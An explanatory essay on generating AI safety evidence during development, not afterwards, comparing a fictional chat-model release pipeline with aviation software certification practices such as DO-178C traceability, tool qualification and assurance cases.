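# Producing AI safety evidence during development instead of writing it up afterwards

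## Safety evidence and what makes it a byproduct of development

Safety evidence is information that supports or undermines a stated claim about a system's safety. AI developers publish much of theirs in model cards and system cards, which describe a model or a deployed product along with its tests, limits and safeguards. They mostly compile these documents around the time of release, from results that various teams already hold. Makers of aviation, medical and security software have tried producing the evidence through the ordinary steps of development instead. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), engineers working under DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, produce the evidence as they build the system, while those who govern AI typically assemble it after deployment, when someone questions compliance.

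### One release, told twice

Halden, an invented company, is about to release a chat model called Wren 2. The model's safety report will contain the sentence "Wren 2 refuses at least 98 per cent of requests for help in writing malware."

In the first telling, the safety lead spends the Monday of the final week asking three teams for their results. One slide gives the malware figure as 98.6 per cent, from a test of 1,000 prompts that an engineer ran more than two weeks earlier. Since then, another team has trained the model further because testers complained that it refused harmless programming questions. The engineer thinks the test covered the version from the 9th, or possibly the 11th. Somebody has also rewritten the grading program's instructions, and nobody is sure whether that was before or after the test. There is no time to rerun the test. The figure goes into the report on Thursday,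 and Halden releases Wren 2 on Friday. The claim may well be true, but no one at the company can show that it is.

In the second scenario, Halden has a pipeline, an automated sequence that builds, trains, tests and releases the model. Whenever training saves a new version, the pipeline runs the same 1,000 prompts and stores the prompts, settings, answers, grades, time and a fingerprint of the version. The version from the 9th scores 98.6 per cent. After the extra training, the score falls to 96.9 per cent, as failures rise from 14 to 31. Release requires 98 per cent, so the pipeline blocks the new version, and the team can read the failing answers that afternoon, sixteen days before launch. Most of the new failures are malware requests phrased as coursework. The team adjusts the training, and the next version scores 98.8 per cent. In the final week, the safety lead consults the stored runs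 while writing the report.

In both versions, people write the report and decide that 98 per cent is good enough. The versions differ in when the results existed and in what anyone can check afterwards.

The sentence about refusals is a claim. The file that the pipeline stores after a run is a record. It becomes evidence when someone connects it to the claim, and it can count for or against that claim. The 96.9 per cent run was probably the most useful evidence Halden had. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and no pipeline supplies it. Here it would have to show that the 1,000 prompts resemble what real users will ask, that the grading program judges correctly, that Halden tested the version it released, and that two failures in a hundred are tolerable. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the same step in OpenAI's and Anthropic's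 system cards, where a benchmark score or the result of a staged attack becomes a claim about capability, mitigation or remaining risk.

Halden's bad week has real counterparts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (relayed by City AM in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). In July 2026 the company's research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired, as quoted by Gizmodo, that it was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened with it. That October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and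 testing systems and working more with outside testers. The same week, it shelved a launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests, so hurried testing can still stop a release.

### Which version is "the model"?

Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. Early training teaches the model to continue text, and later stages shape its behaviour as an assistant. During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. An evaluation runs one of these copies on a fixed set of tasks and grades its responses. Release makes a final copy available to users, usually with filters and standing instructions added.

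Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes this sequence in practice. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then determines the model's risk level from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The two products have identical weights, but Fable, the one on general sale, has stricter safeguards. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better when the system prompt, the standing text it receives before a user's first message, included safety instructions. If a refusal score is reported with only the weights identified, readers can't tell which product it describes. For safety purposes, a "version" therefore has to include the weights and everything the developer adds to them, such as safeguards and the system prompt.

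### Three tests for byproduct evidence

Byproduct evidence is a record that passes three tests: origin, timing and version. The development work itself must have produced the record, in a step the team would have taken even if no one had wanted a report. The record must date from that step rather than being reconstructed later, and it must identify exactly which system it concerns. Halden's slide passes the origin test because the engineer ran the evaluation to guide training, but it fails the version test, so it is not byproduct evidence.

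Software can do much of this automatically. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that developers wrap around an existing training script. While the script runs, the tool hashes the input data and the resulting weights, and lists the software packages and hardware in use. A hash is a short string calculated from a file that changes whenever the file does, so it serves as the fingerprint in the Halden story. According to the paper, teams normally write risk registers and slide decks that have no connection to the training code, and an auditor who asks for proof gets evidence that is six months old.

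Evidence can pass the tests without a machine recording it, and people still have to do the writing. Ferreira Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva (2025) built tools that record who changed which file, and when, each time an aerospace programmer submits a change for review (*From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations*). Companies had mostly compiled that history by hand at the end of a project. Engineers still write the requirements, the design and the tests, and the tools keep the records that connect them.

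### Automated writing is something else

A program can also write safety documents after the work is over, and the result can look just like byproduct evidence. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that assess compliance with AI regulation, uses a prompt that gives a language model a passage of the EU AI Act and a brief outline of a system, then asks for technical documentation that conforms to a set "compliance profile". The prompt calls for realistic and mutually consistent facts, with evidence and rationale, and tells the model to "show it, don't tell it" when conveying the profile. It supplies no test logs. This is a sensible way to make benchmark material, but it also means that readers of safety documents cannot treat detail and coherence as signs that somebody did the work, since a model can now produce both with almost no effort.

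*Agile V* (2026), a framework for engineering with AI agents, is a borderline case. Its "Compliance Auditor" agent produced six kinds of document during development, and the paper classes all of them as by-products. The test execution log comes from the tests as they run, and each entry carries the number of the development cycle, which identifies the code less precisely than a hash would. The traceability matrix, which links requirements to tests, has a similar status if the agent updates it with each change. The decision rationale is a by-product if the agent recorded the reasons when it or the engineers made the decision. If the agent inferred them later from finished code, the document is automated writing, even if it was completed before the project ended. The validation summary is clearly a composed text.

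### Six hard cases

A log from an automatic software test clearly qualifies as a byproduct of development. Engineers run these tests on every change to find out whether it broke something, and the test program writes the log as it runs, including the identifier of the code it tested. Without that identifier, the log would not qualify, no matter how detailed it was. The log is also only a record until someone connects it to a claim, and even ten thousand passing tests of a login page are not evidence for a claim about malware.

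An evaluation rerun only for the report is not byproduct evidence, because the development work didn't need it. It may still be excellent safety evidence, and it does well on timing and version, often better than the original run. If Halden's safety lead had found a spare day in that final week, the best use of it would have been to rerun the evaluation on the release version. But whoever orders a rerun for a report knows which result would be convenient and can stop once it turns up, so the file should include the earlier runs too. If Halden's release process required a fresh run on every candidate, whatever the score, the same run would be part of the development work and would count as byproduct evidence.

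When a language model writes a card from stored logs, only the logs count as a byproduct of development, because the model composed the card afterwards. Every figure in the card may be right, but a reader who wants evidence would need to trace each one back to the run it came from.

An engineer's same-day note counts as a byproduct of development if the engineer wrote it to get the work done, rather than for an auditor, and named the checkpoint. For example, someone at Halden might write in the team's running log that training became unstable overnight and that they restarted from the previous checkpoint with a gentler setting. Colleagues on the next shift need to know that. The note may be the only record of why they restarted, since most machine logs don't include the reason. It is less reliable than a machine log in other respects, because people round numbers and leave out their own mistakes.

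A code review approval is also a byproduct of development, but it supports only a narrow claim. The review system records the approval as it happens and links it to a specific change, which the team could not have merged without it. The record is good evidence that a certain account approved that change at that time. It is very poor evidence that the person behind the account read the change, and no evidence that the change is safe.

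A valid test of an earlier checkpoint is byproduct evidence about that checkpoint. To use it for a claim about the released model, a developer must also argue that nothing relevant changed in between. Whether this holds was disputed at OpenAI in 2025. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called testing intermediate checkpoints bad practice, while the company maintained that they were nearly identical to the final models. A single round of extra training can change a model, as when Halden's lost 1.7 percentage points. A claim that two versions are nearly identical therefore needs its own evidence, such as a small set of evaluations run on both.

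Sometimes it is better to test the earlier checkpoint. For several of its biology evaluations, Anthropic reported scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the usual safeguards against harmful answers, because a model that refuses a question looks less capable than it is. A developer who wants to know the most a model could do for an attacker has good reason to prefer that score, as long as readers can see which snapshot it came from.

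### Four premises, and what could defeat them

The argument for building evidence into development depends on four conditions. Byproduct evidence must cost less over a product's life than reports written at the end. It must record more accurately what the developer did, and to which version. It must help reviewers judge safety better. And producing it must not take effort away from the search for hazards.

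How soon a pipeline saves work depends on how often a developer releases. A handwritten report takes roughly the same number of days each time, c, whereas a pipeline takes a larger number, F, to build once and a smaller number, m, to maintain at each release. The pipeline therefore breaks even after F/(c − m) releases. With made-up figures of 120 days to build, 5 to maintain and 20 for the report, it breaks even after eight releases. That would take about a year for a company that ships a model every six weeks, and sixteen years for the maker of a device that changes every two years.

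There are signs that c is large and that the work is dull. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of software developers, 14.2 per cent described compliance work as draining although it needed little engineering expertise, and one complained of security reviews with a hundred questions, where much of the work was fetching data. *Agile V* compares its automatically generated documents with three to five days of traditional effort per project, based on a demonstration with eight requirements. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues argue that their tool turns "a recurring audit cost" into one that a team spreads over the life of its pipeline, but they did not measure this. The savings of 40 to 70 per cent they cite come from earlier work on regulatory technology, and the lead author founded the company that develops the tool.

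The objection is that maintaining the pipeline may take too much work. Tests of advanced models go out of date quickly, and each new test needs new supporting code and a new grader that someone has checked. If this maintenance takes as much work as writing the report did, the pipeline never makes up for the effort of building it. The premise that the pipeline saves work seems sound for checks that stay the same from one model to the next, but unproven for checks that change.

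The strongest evidence on accuracy is the list of corrections at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June and runs to more than 300 pages. By 25 June Anthropic had replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections, corrected the effort setting reported as Fable 5's best on one benchmark from "max" to "high", and withdrawn its description of a grading change that the published runs had not used. A test run can store all three facts, and a figure drawn straight from the stored run would have carried the right label. Another correction concerned the summary, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the card had "very low", but that rating is a judgement that no test run contains.

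The September card seems to contain a similar inconsistency. Anthropic says at the start of its summary of risk findings that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot, but a few pages later it says that several biology scores come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The first statement may have a narrower scope than it appears to. A checkpoint identifier beside each score would show which snapshot produced it.

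*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers similar evidence from a much smaller project. Its researchers worked through a certification catalogue while building a system that recognises emotions in faces, and concluded that documentation written this way "captured actual system properties". They assessed their own process, on one system.

The accuracy premise holds for what ran and on which version, but not for whether the developer measured the right thing. If the answer key contains an error, the pipeline will store a wrong score every time it runs, each with a correct fingerprint. A credit-scoring demonstration by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues shows a related problem. One check compares outcomes for men and women as a ratio, with 0.80 as the pass mark. The paper's results give 0.818, which passes, but the accompanying text gives rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68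 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may describe different data, but the paper does not explain the difference. Someone who saw only the word "pass" would not know about the discrepancy.

Such records may not help reviewers judge better if there are too many to read. If Halden saves 40 checkpoints and runs 200 evaluations on each, it has 8,000 evaluation records by launch, and an outside reviewer with a week will read only a handful. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* offers the most convincing remedy, which is to write down at the start what evidence will demonstrate compliance, what would make it sufficient and how deviations will feed back. The developers in *To Copilot and Beyond* wanted something compatible with that, a tool that fetches the evidence and drafts answers with references, timestamps and explicit gaps, but they did not want it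 to declare a service compliant. The gaps may be the most valuable part, because a reviewer can find a test that nobody ran only by comparing the logs with a list made beforehand.

Less evidence supports this premise than the accuracy premise. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues showed that their software generates files in a valid format, but not that auditors make better decisions with those files. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same flawed systems, one group with a conventional report and the other with indexed records, and count the flaws each group finds. Without such a test, the premise is a reasonable bet only if the developer writes the claims first, instead of storing everything and hoping the records will turn out to be useful.

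The premise about effort is the most likely to fail. Engineers are drawn to checks with a number and a threshold because those can be completed, while the search for hazards has no end point. A team can then satisfy the form of a requirement without doing the safety work behind it. But the questions in the certification catalogue led the emotion-recognition researchers to improve their system as well as describe it. In the credit-scoring demonstration, an automatic check on age served as both evidence and hazard search. Before training began, it found a ratio of 0.286 against a required 0.50, and in its strictest mode the tool would have halted the run.

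The check found the age disparity because someone had thought to test for age. The team's fix then addressed only gender, and the age disparity stayed on file as an open item for a later cycle. That is forgivable in a demonstration, but in a product, customers would still have the problem however well it was recorded. Hazards that no one has listed are not even recorded. Halden's pipeline caught the coursework trick because a few of its 1,000 prompts happened to use it, and it would have missed the same request in a language that the prompts left out. Finding that gap takes a person with time and a suspicious mind. Automatic records can free some of that time, but managers decide how to use it, and a company under pressure to launch may just launch sooner.

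## How aviation software links requirements to tests automatically

Halden's pipeline could block a bad version because someone had already written down the score a release needed. Makers of airborne software write down much more: what the aircraft needs from the software, what the software must do to provide it, and how each part will work. They link each statement to the corresponding code and tests. Their main guidance is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later.

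The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software meets the regulations. A company that uses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective that applies to its software and produce the supporting records on request.

### Five levels

Engineers first work out how a software failure would affect the aircraft, and the severity of that effect sets the software's level. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the number of objectives at each level.

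| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths | 71 | 43 |
| B | Large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 41 |
| C | Significant loss of safety margin, with discomfort or possible injuries | 62 | 34 |
| D | Slight loss of safety margin or some extra work for the crew | 26 | 9 |
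| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result the company has to demonstrate, for example that the source code follows the project's coding standard. The number of objectives drops most between Levels C and D. At Level D, a company doesn't have to trace its requirements down to the source code. Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but the higher levels also require more checks by someone other than the person who did the work. DO-178C warns against using its tables of objectives as checklists, since they leave out part of what compliance involves.

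Before writing the requirements, the company writes five plans for meeting the objectives and submits one of them to the regulator as the basis for agreement. Audits usually follow at four points: when the plans are ready, when at least half the code has passed review, when at least half the tests have passed review, and at the end. The middle two audits give the company a good reason to keep its records current.

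### One requirement, from the aircraft to the test log

Suppose a company is writing software that sounds a horn when a pilot is about to land with the wheels up. The aircraft's designers have given the company a system requirement, SYS-12: the aircraft shall warn the crew if it is below 500 feet with the flaps set for landing and the landing gear not locked down.

The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which covers what the software must do but not how. HLR-40 requires the software to switch on the horn within one second of those conditions arising. The team then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. LLR-112 requires the software to read the height, flap and gear sensors every 100 milliseconds. LLR-113 requires it to switch on the horn after three consecutive readings meet the conditions, so that one faulty reading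 doesn't set it off. LLR-114 requires it to use a height calculated from air pressure if the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, fails.

A programmer writes a function for each low-level requirement. Testers write test cases from the requirements, without relying on the code. TC-202 puts the aircraft at 490 feet with the left wheel unlocked and passes if the horn sounds within a second. TC-203 supplies two readings that meet the conditions and a third that doesn't, and passes if the horn stays silent. Each test case has a procedure, a script that feeds its values to the flight computer, and each run of the procedure produces a result.

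Ribeiro and colleagues list the pairs that the links must join in both directions: system and high-level requirements, high-level and low-level requirements, low-level requirements and code, software requirements and test cases, test cases and procedures, and procedures and results. A trace table, or traceability matrix, sets these links out in rows. This is a shortened one for the horn:

| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Test cases | Result |
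|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-12 | HLR-40 | LLR-112 | ReadSensors | TC-201 | Pass |
| SYS-12 | HLR-40 | LLR-113 | GearCheck | TC-202, TC-203 | Pass |
| SYS-12 | HLR-40 | LLR-114 | PickHeight | none | none |
| none | none | none | MuteHorn | none | none |

PickHeight has a requirement but no test. Perhaps the tester overlooked LLR-114, or someone added it late. Either way, the company doesn't know whether the horn works when the altimeter has failed. Anyone can see that from the table without understanding the code.

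A programmer who was tired of the noise in the lab added MuteHorn, a function that silences the horn when someone holds down the test button for five seconds. It works as intended, but no requirement calls for it, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains that code without a requirement counts as a certification finding whether or not it functions correctly. Nobody has considered what happens if a pilot's knee rests against the button during an approach. The team can either delete the function or write a requirement for it, assess its safety and test it.

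If the programmer had put the same lines inside GearCheck, the table would have looked fine, because GearCheck has a requirement and two tests. The team guards against this with coverage analysis, which means running the tests it derived from the requirements and recording which parts of the code ran. No requirement mentions holding down the button, so no test holds it down, and the analysis shows that the muting lines never ran.

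The depth of this analysis depends on the software's level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the code, and at Level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At Level A, the team must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the horn, the team needs one pair of tests that differ only in height, one pair that differ only in flap setting and one pair that differ only in gear position, and the horn must sound in only one test of each pair.

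A table with no gaps can still be wrong. If someone links TC-203 to LLR-114 by mistake, the gap disappears, but the altimeter failure remains untested. And if 500 feet is too low to give the pilot time to react, every test will still pass. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, notes that DO-178C leaves it to the engineers responsible for the wider system to determine whether the software requirements are the right ones.

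### How a code review can fill in the table

On a real project, the trace tables are large spreadsheets that draw on several programs, and filling them in by hand is slow. The tools that Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues built with an aerospace subcontractor fill them in from the pull request, where a programmer submits a change for colleagues to review. One tool, the Certification Manager, monitors the project's files, and another, the Certification Packager, assembles the documents.

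If the horn team used these tools, the programmer would write LLR-114 in a header file, which accompanies the main code and describes its contents. Tags in the file mark the requirement. When the programmer submits the file, the code repository alerts the Certification Manager, a program that extracts the new requirement and copies it into IBM DOORS, the requirements database that aerospace companies normally use. DOORS assigns an identification number, and the Certification Manager records which requirement the number belongs to. The Certification Manager also writes the new requirements to a Word document and saves it in the repository with the updated header file.

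Colleagues review the low-level requirement before anyone writes code for it, and the code goes in a later pull request. At each pull request, the Certification Manager logs the changes, updates the trace tables and flags anything unusual. The log keeps the changes in order, so an auditor could check that LLR-114 existed before PickHeight. The order matters because a requirement written to match existing code will also match its mistakes.

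The work passes through four stages: specification, implementation, software testing, and testing on the actual hardware. At the end of each stage, the Certification Manager gathers the files produced so far into a package, and a person checks that nothing is missing. Through the first three stages, this package is only a collection of files and a log of events. To produce the certification documents at the end of a release or a sprint (a work period of up to a month), someone starts the Certification Packager, which reads a list of the relevant tasks, fetches their files and generates a report. This works because DO-178C specifies the contents of each document in enough detail for a simple configuration file to match project files to the sections of a template. Staff check everything once more before the documents go to the client.

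So far the tools produce the Software Requirements Document and the Software Configuration Index, which identifies the files that make up a version. The authors chose these two as the most difficult and call the other documents trivial. That seems optimistic, because DO-178C also requires a Software Accomplishment Summary, which compares what the company did with what it had planned, and a template can't supply the reasons a team departed from its plan.

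The authors developed the tools over three years around one company's working practices, and they say other companies may have to adapt them. People still have to review every package. The paper concludes that the tools "drastically reduce manual effort and human errors", but it doesn't compare hours or error counts with and without them. The paper is good evidence that a program can collect trace records during development, but weak evidence of how much time this saves.

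*CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025), which shares an author with the earlier work, describes a tool that helps engineers handle changes. If an airline wanted the horn to sound at 600 feet, an engineer could enter the request and get a map of the requirements, code and tests that need to change. The tool also looks for gaps in the links between them. Aerospace specialists who gave feedback on it thought it might reduce manual work, but it is a proof of concept, and the authors have not yet completed case studies on industrial projects.

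The one large measured saving in this area doesn't come from automation. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, compared two Level A projects. The one that worked in sprints took 76 per cent less effort per requirement than the one that completed each phase before starting the next. Umer lists automated documentation among future improvements. The sprint project also needed more verification work because the team repeated checks in every sprint, which suggests why teams that work this way would want automation.

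### When the tool needs evidence of its own

Mistakes by the Portuguese tools pose little danger as long as people review every package. If the company dropped those reviews, it would have to qualify the tools, which means showing that they are reliable enough for their output to replace a human check. RTCA published the guidance for this, DO-330, on the same day as DO-178C.

*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group that RTCA and EUROCAE run together, explains that a company must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Companies usually don't have to qualify compilers, which translate source code into instructions that the computer can run. Although a compiler's output goes into the aircraft, the company checks that output when it tests the finished program.

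How closely a tool is scrutinized depends on the harm it could do if faulty and on the level of the software. DO-178C defines three criteria for the tool, which together with the software level determine its tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5.

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
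| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the company also relies on the tool to drop or reduce another check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives. It applies, for example, to a program that turns diagrams into Level A code when nobody compares the code with the diagrams. TQL-5 has 14 objectives, and none of them requires records of how the tool's maker built it. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are at TQL-5.

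The gap between 76 and 14 reflects how an error would reach the aircraft. A code generator can introduce an error itself. If it writes 50 feet where the diagram has 500, the horn will sound far too late. A checking tool can only miss a mistake that already exists, and a later test may still find it.

Criterion 2 exists because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking. Suppose the horn team has a program that checks whether code follows the coding standard. If the team uses it only for this check, criterion 3 applies. Criterion 2 applies if the team also argues that code passing the check needs fewer tests, because that removes a layer. As Pothon explains, the Level A team would then need TQL-4, which requires a description of everything the tool does and proof that the description is accurate. A team that can't get these from the supplier can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it has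 to keep the tests it wanted to drop.

A program that only generates evidence can make an aircraft less safe, even though nothing it produces ever flies. Suppose the horn team changes LLR-113 so that the horn needs five readings in a row instead of three. The horn will now sound later, so the team should repeat TC-202 to check that it still sounds within a second. But the team's trace tool matches results to requirements by number and doesn't check dates, so it finds the old pass for TC-202 and marks the row complete. An engineer filling in the table by hand might have noticed that the result was older than the requirement, but with the tool, nobody opens the log, and the aircraft flies with an untested change.

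This trace tool can hide an error, so without human review it would need at least TQL-5. A tool that copies requirements from one place to another could need a stricter level. If it cut off the end of LLR-113 and a programmer worked from the shortened text, the aircraft would lack the behaviour described in the missing words. The grading program in Halden's pipeline is closer to the trace tool because it can't make Wren 2 more dangerous, but it can pass a harmful answer that a person would have caught.

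A company also qualifies a tool only for a particular project, version and setting. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a company that reuses an unchanged tool in unchanged conditions doesn't have to requalify it. If the computers or software around the tool change, the company has to show that the new setting is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, it has to analyse the effects and requalify whatever is affected. Developers who update their test tools every week would find this very demanding, and they would probably have to automate the requalification too.

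### Generating the code as well as the links

*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020) describes a more automated process designed at the Technical University of Munich. Engineers write requirements, then draw the software's behaviour as a diagram of connected blocks, which serves as the low-level requirements. A computer can simulate the diagram, and a code generator can turn it into source code, so generating the code also links it to the low-level requirements.

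Engineers can test the diagram before there is any code. They then run the same test cases on the generated code and on the flight hardware, and each test stays linked to its requirement. A program called SimPol creates the links between the requirements database, the diagrams and the tests. It highlights a link when either linked item changes, which would have drawn the horn team's attention to TC-202.

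Another program, mrails, records which source files each report and test result depends on. After a change, it regenerates only those that are out of date. Whenever an engineer submits new work, a server runs the relevant tests and blocks the merge into the main version if they fail.

The Portuguese tools mostly record and package what people have done, while the Munich process also does part of the engineering. It writes code, runs simulations, looks for certain kinds of programming error and measures coverage. Its code generator could put an error into the aircraft, so the Munich team uses a separate program to check the generated code against the diagram. Under DO-330, a company doesn't have to qualify a generator if something independent verifies its output. The checking program can miss an error but can't create one, so the company can qualify it at a less demanding level. Similarly,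 if a language model drafts a safety document, an AI developer could have a simple, well-tested program compare every figure with the stored runs.

The Munich team designed the process for prototypes and experimental aircraft, and selected only some of the DO-178C objectives, partly by how easily a tool could automate them. For example, software confirmed that no trace links were missing, but the team left the manual check that the links were correct for any later certification because it would have taken too long. In the horn example, this process would have detected that LLR-114 had no test, but it might not have detected a test linked to LLR-114 by mistake.

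For their trial, Dmitriev and colleagues built a system that disconnects the autopilot within 100 milliseconds when a pilot presses a button. They estimated that it took about half the usual effort for Level C software, because they produced 30 lines of code per person per day and the industry figure is 15. The comparison is rough, because the system was small, the team had skipped some of the manual work, and a program wrote the code. More encouragingly, after the team thoroughly simulated the diagrams, tests of the generated code and the hardware found no bugs in that part of the software.

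### What a trained model lacks

Both sets of tools depend on work that people do beforehand, above all writing requirements before the code. A tool can flag that LLR-114 has no test only because somebody wrote LLR-114. When requirements change during an aerospace project, the team changes the text first and then follows the links to the code and tests.

Halden can build part of this trace table for an AI model without much trouble. If it decides before training that Wren 2 must refuse at least 98 per cent of malware requests, it can link that requirement to the 1,000 prompts, to each run and to the version it tested. But most of what people want from a chat model is not written in any such requirement, and nobody could list everything it should do when users ask for help with a divorce, a proof or a poem. Aviation regulators expect this problem even with much narrower systems. In a paper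 for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA, the European regulator, warned that the behaviour of systems that learn from data "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

Wren 2 has no link from requirement to code. An engineer can open PickHeight and read how it carries out LLR-114. Wren 2's refusals come from billions of weights that training adjusted together, and no programmer wrote any of those weights to meet a requirement. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine-learning functions as inferred from data, whereas conventional ones are coded from requirements. An earlier EASA report, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, states that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

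Without that link, developers also lose a way to find unrequested behaviour, which is probably the most serious loss. Coverage analysis exposed the muting code because it was a separate set of lines that no test had run. In an ordinary neural network, almost any prompt uses nearly all of the weights, so a coverage report would show close to 100 per cent after a single question and reveal nothing about what else the model can do. When Wren 2 began helping with malware requests phrased as coursework, the model had no unused part for developers to find.

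Airborne software is also repeatable. The horn software always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a single pass on TC-202 settles that case. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and working code on the next. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* treats this as a central reason why DO-178C breaks down for AI. Developers can partly deal with the randomness by running each prompt many times. It is harder to know what a test implies about nearby cases. An engineer who sees the horn sound at 490 feet can expect it to sound at 480, because the code compares the height with one number. Wren 2's refusal of one malware request is much weaker evidence that it will refuse a reworded version.

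Some parts of an AI product are ordinary software, which developers can trace in the usual way. If a filter has to block any answer that a classifier scores above 0.9, a programmer can link that rule to its code and tests, although the classifier's scores come from another trained model. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also suggests tracing the documents that govern an AI system, such as a system prompt. Each instruction would link to a way of checking it, and each check would link back to an instruction. The paper promotes its author's own framework for this, but the suggestion is sensible and need not take much work. It would show which instructions nobody had tested, though only test results could show whether the model follows them.

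The aviation industry is writing separate guidance for machine learning, ED-324, which EUROCAE lists as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, it replaces complete requirements with a complete description of the conditions in which the system will operate. Under the draft, developers also trace data and model versions, where DO-178C has them trace code, and set statistical limits on performance. This could work for a camera system that finds the runway in fog, because engineers can list the runways, weather and light it will meet. Describing the operating conditions is much harder for a chat model, because users can type anything. EASA's proposed rules for AI cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency has left generative AI for a later extension.

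## Safety arguments that are rechecked when evidence changes

The trace table for the landing-gear horn shows which test covers which requirement, but it doesn't explain why passing those tests makes a landing safe. Much of that reasoning was done in advance, when DO-178C's objectives were chosen. A company that builds a chat model has no comparable standard, so it has to write out the reasoning itself. Engineers call the result an assurance case, or a safety case if it concerns safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise construction have since adopted them.

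### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Suppose a company claims that its drone never leaves the area where it has permission to fly. Its evidence is the records of 1,000 simulated flights with different winds, speeds and take-off points, in which the drone always stayed inside the boundary. Its argument might be that a search program picked the flights most likely to cause a breach. The argument also relies on assumptions that the flights don't test, including that the simulator models gusts accurately.

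*Automated Evidence Generation for Continuous Certification*, a talk by Castillo-Effen (2022) of Lockheed Martin, uses a drone boundary like this one. It describes CertGATE, a program that packages each set of results with its claim, argument, context and assumptions. Without the package, a reader can't tell what 1,000 valid records prove. Even if all of them are accurate, a real gust could still blow the drone over the boundary. Another 10,000 simulated flights wouldn't help, because they would all rely on the same simulator.

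Packaging the parts together also lets a computer search the case. In a small example from *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs* (Castillo-Effen, 2024), the claim that a system is secure rests on two smaller claims, that it uses strong encryption and that it has passed all its security tests. Only the claim about tests has evidence, and a one-line query identifies the encryption claim as unfinished. A second query checks that every claim has some evidence, but an irrelevant file would satisfy it.

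### ARCOS and DesCert

DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS), a programme to automate much of this work. According to *ARCOS*, DARPA's description of the programme, the amount of evidence can overwhelm human experts, so that their evaluations are superficial, incomplete or take unacceptably long. The experts also have biases and often have to interpret vague rules, so their verdicts vary. They also have to re-evaluate a component for every system that uses it. GE (2022), one of the contractors, said that recertifying modest code changes could take a year and cost $5 million.

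DARPA wanted tools that would generate evidence, store it with a record of its origin, build assurance cases from it and assess how much confidence to place in each case. The DesCert project, with a team from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, worked on generating evidence for new software. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial on the part of a drone's software that takes over when the battery runs low, the GPS signal fails, the drone loses contact with the ground station or it crosses its boundary.

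The engineers began with a plain description of how the drone should respond to each failure. While rewriting it as precise requirements in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that software can analyse, they noticed that it didn't cover a low battery combined with a loss of GPS. The drone had to fly home on a low battery, but it can't find its way home without GPS. The engineers added a rule that it should land immediately if both happened.

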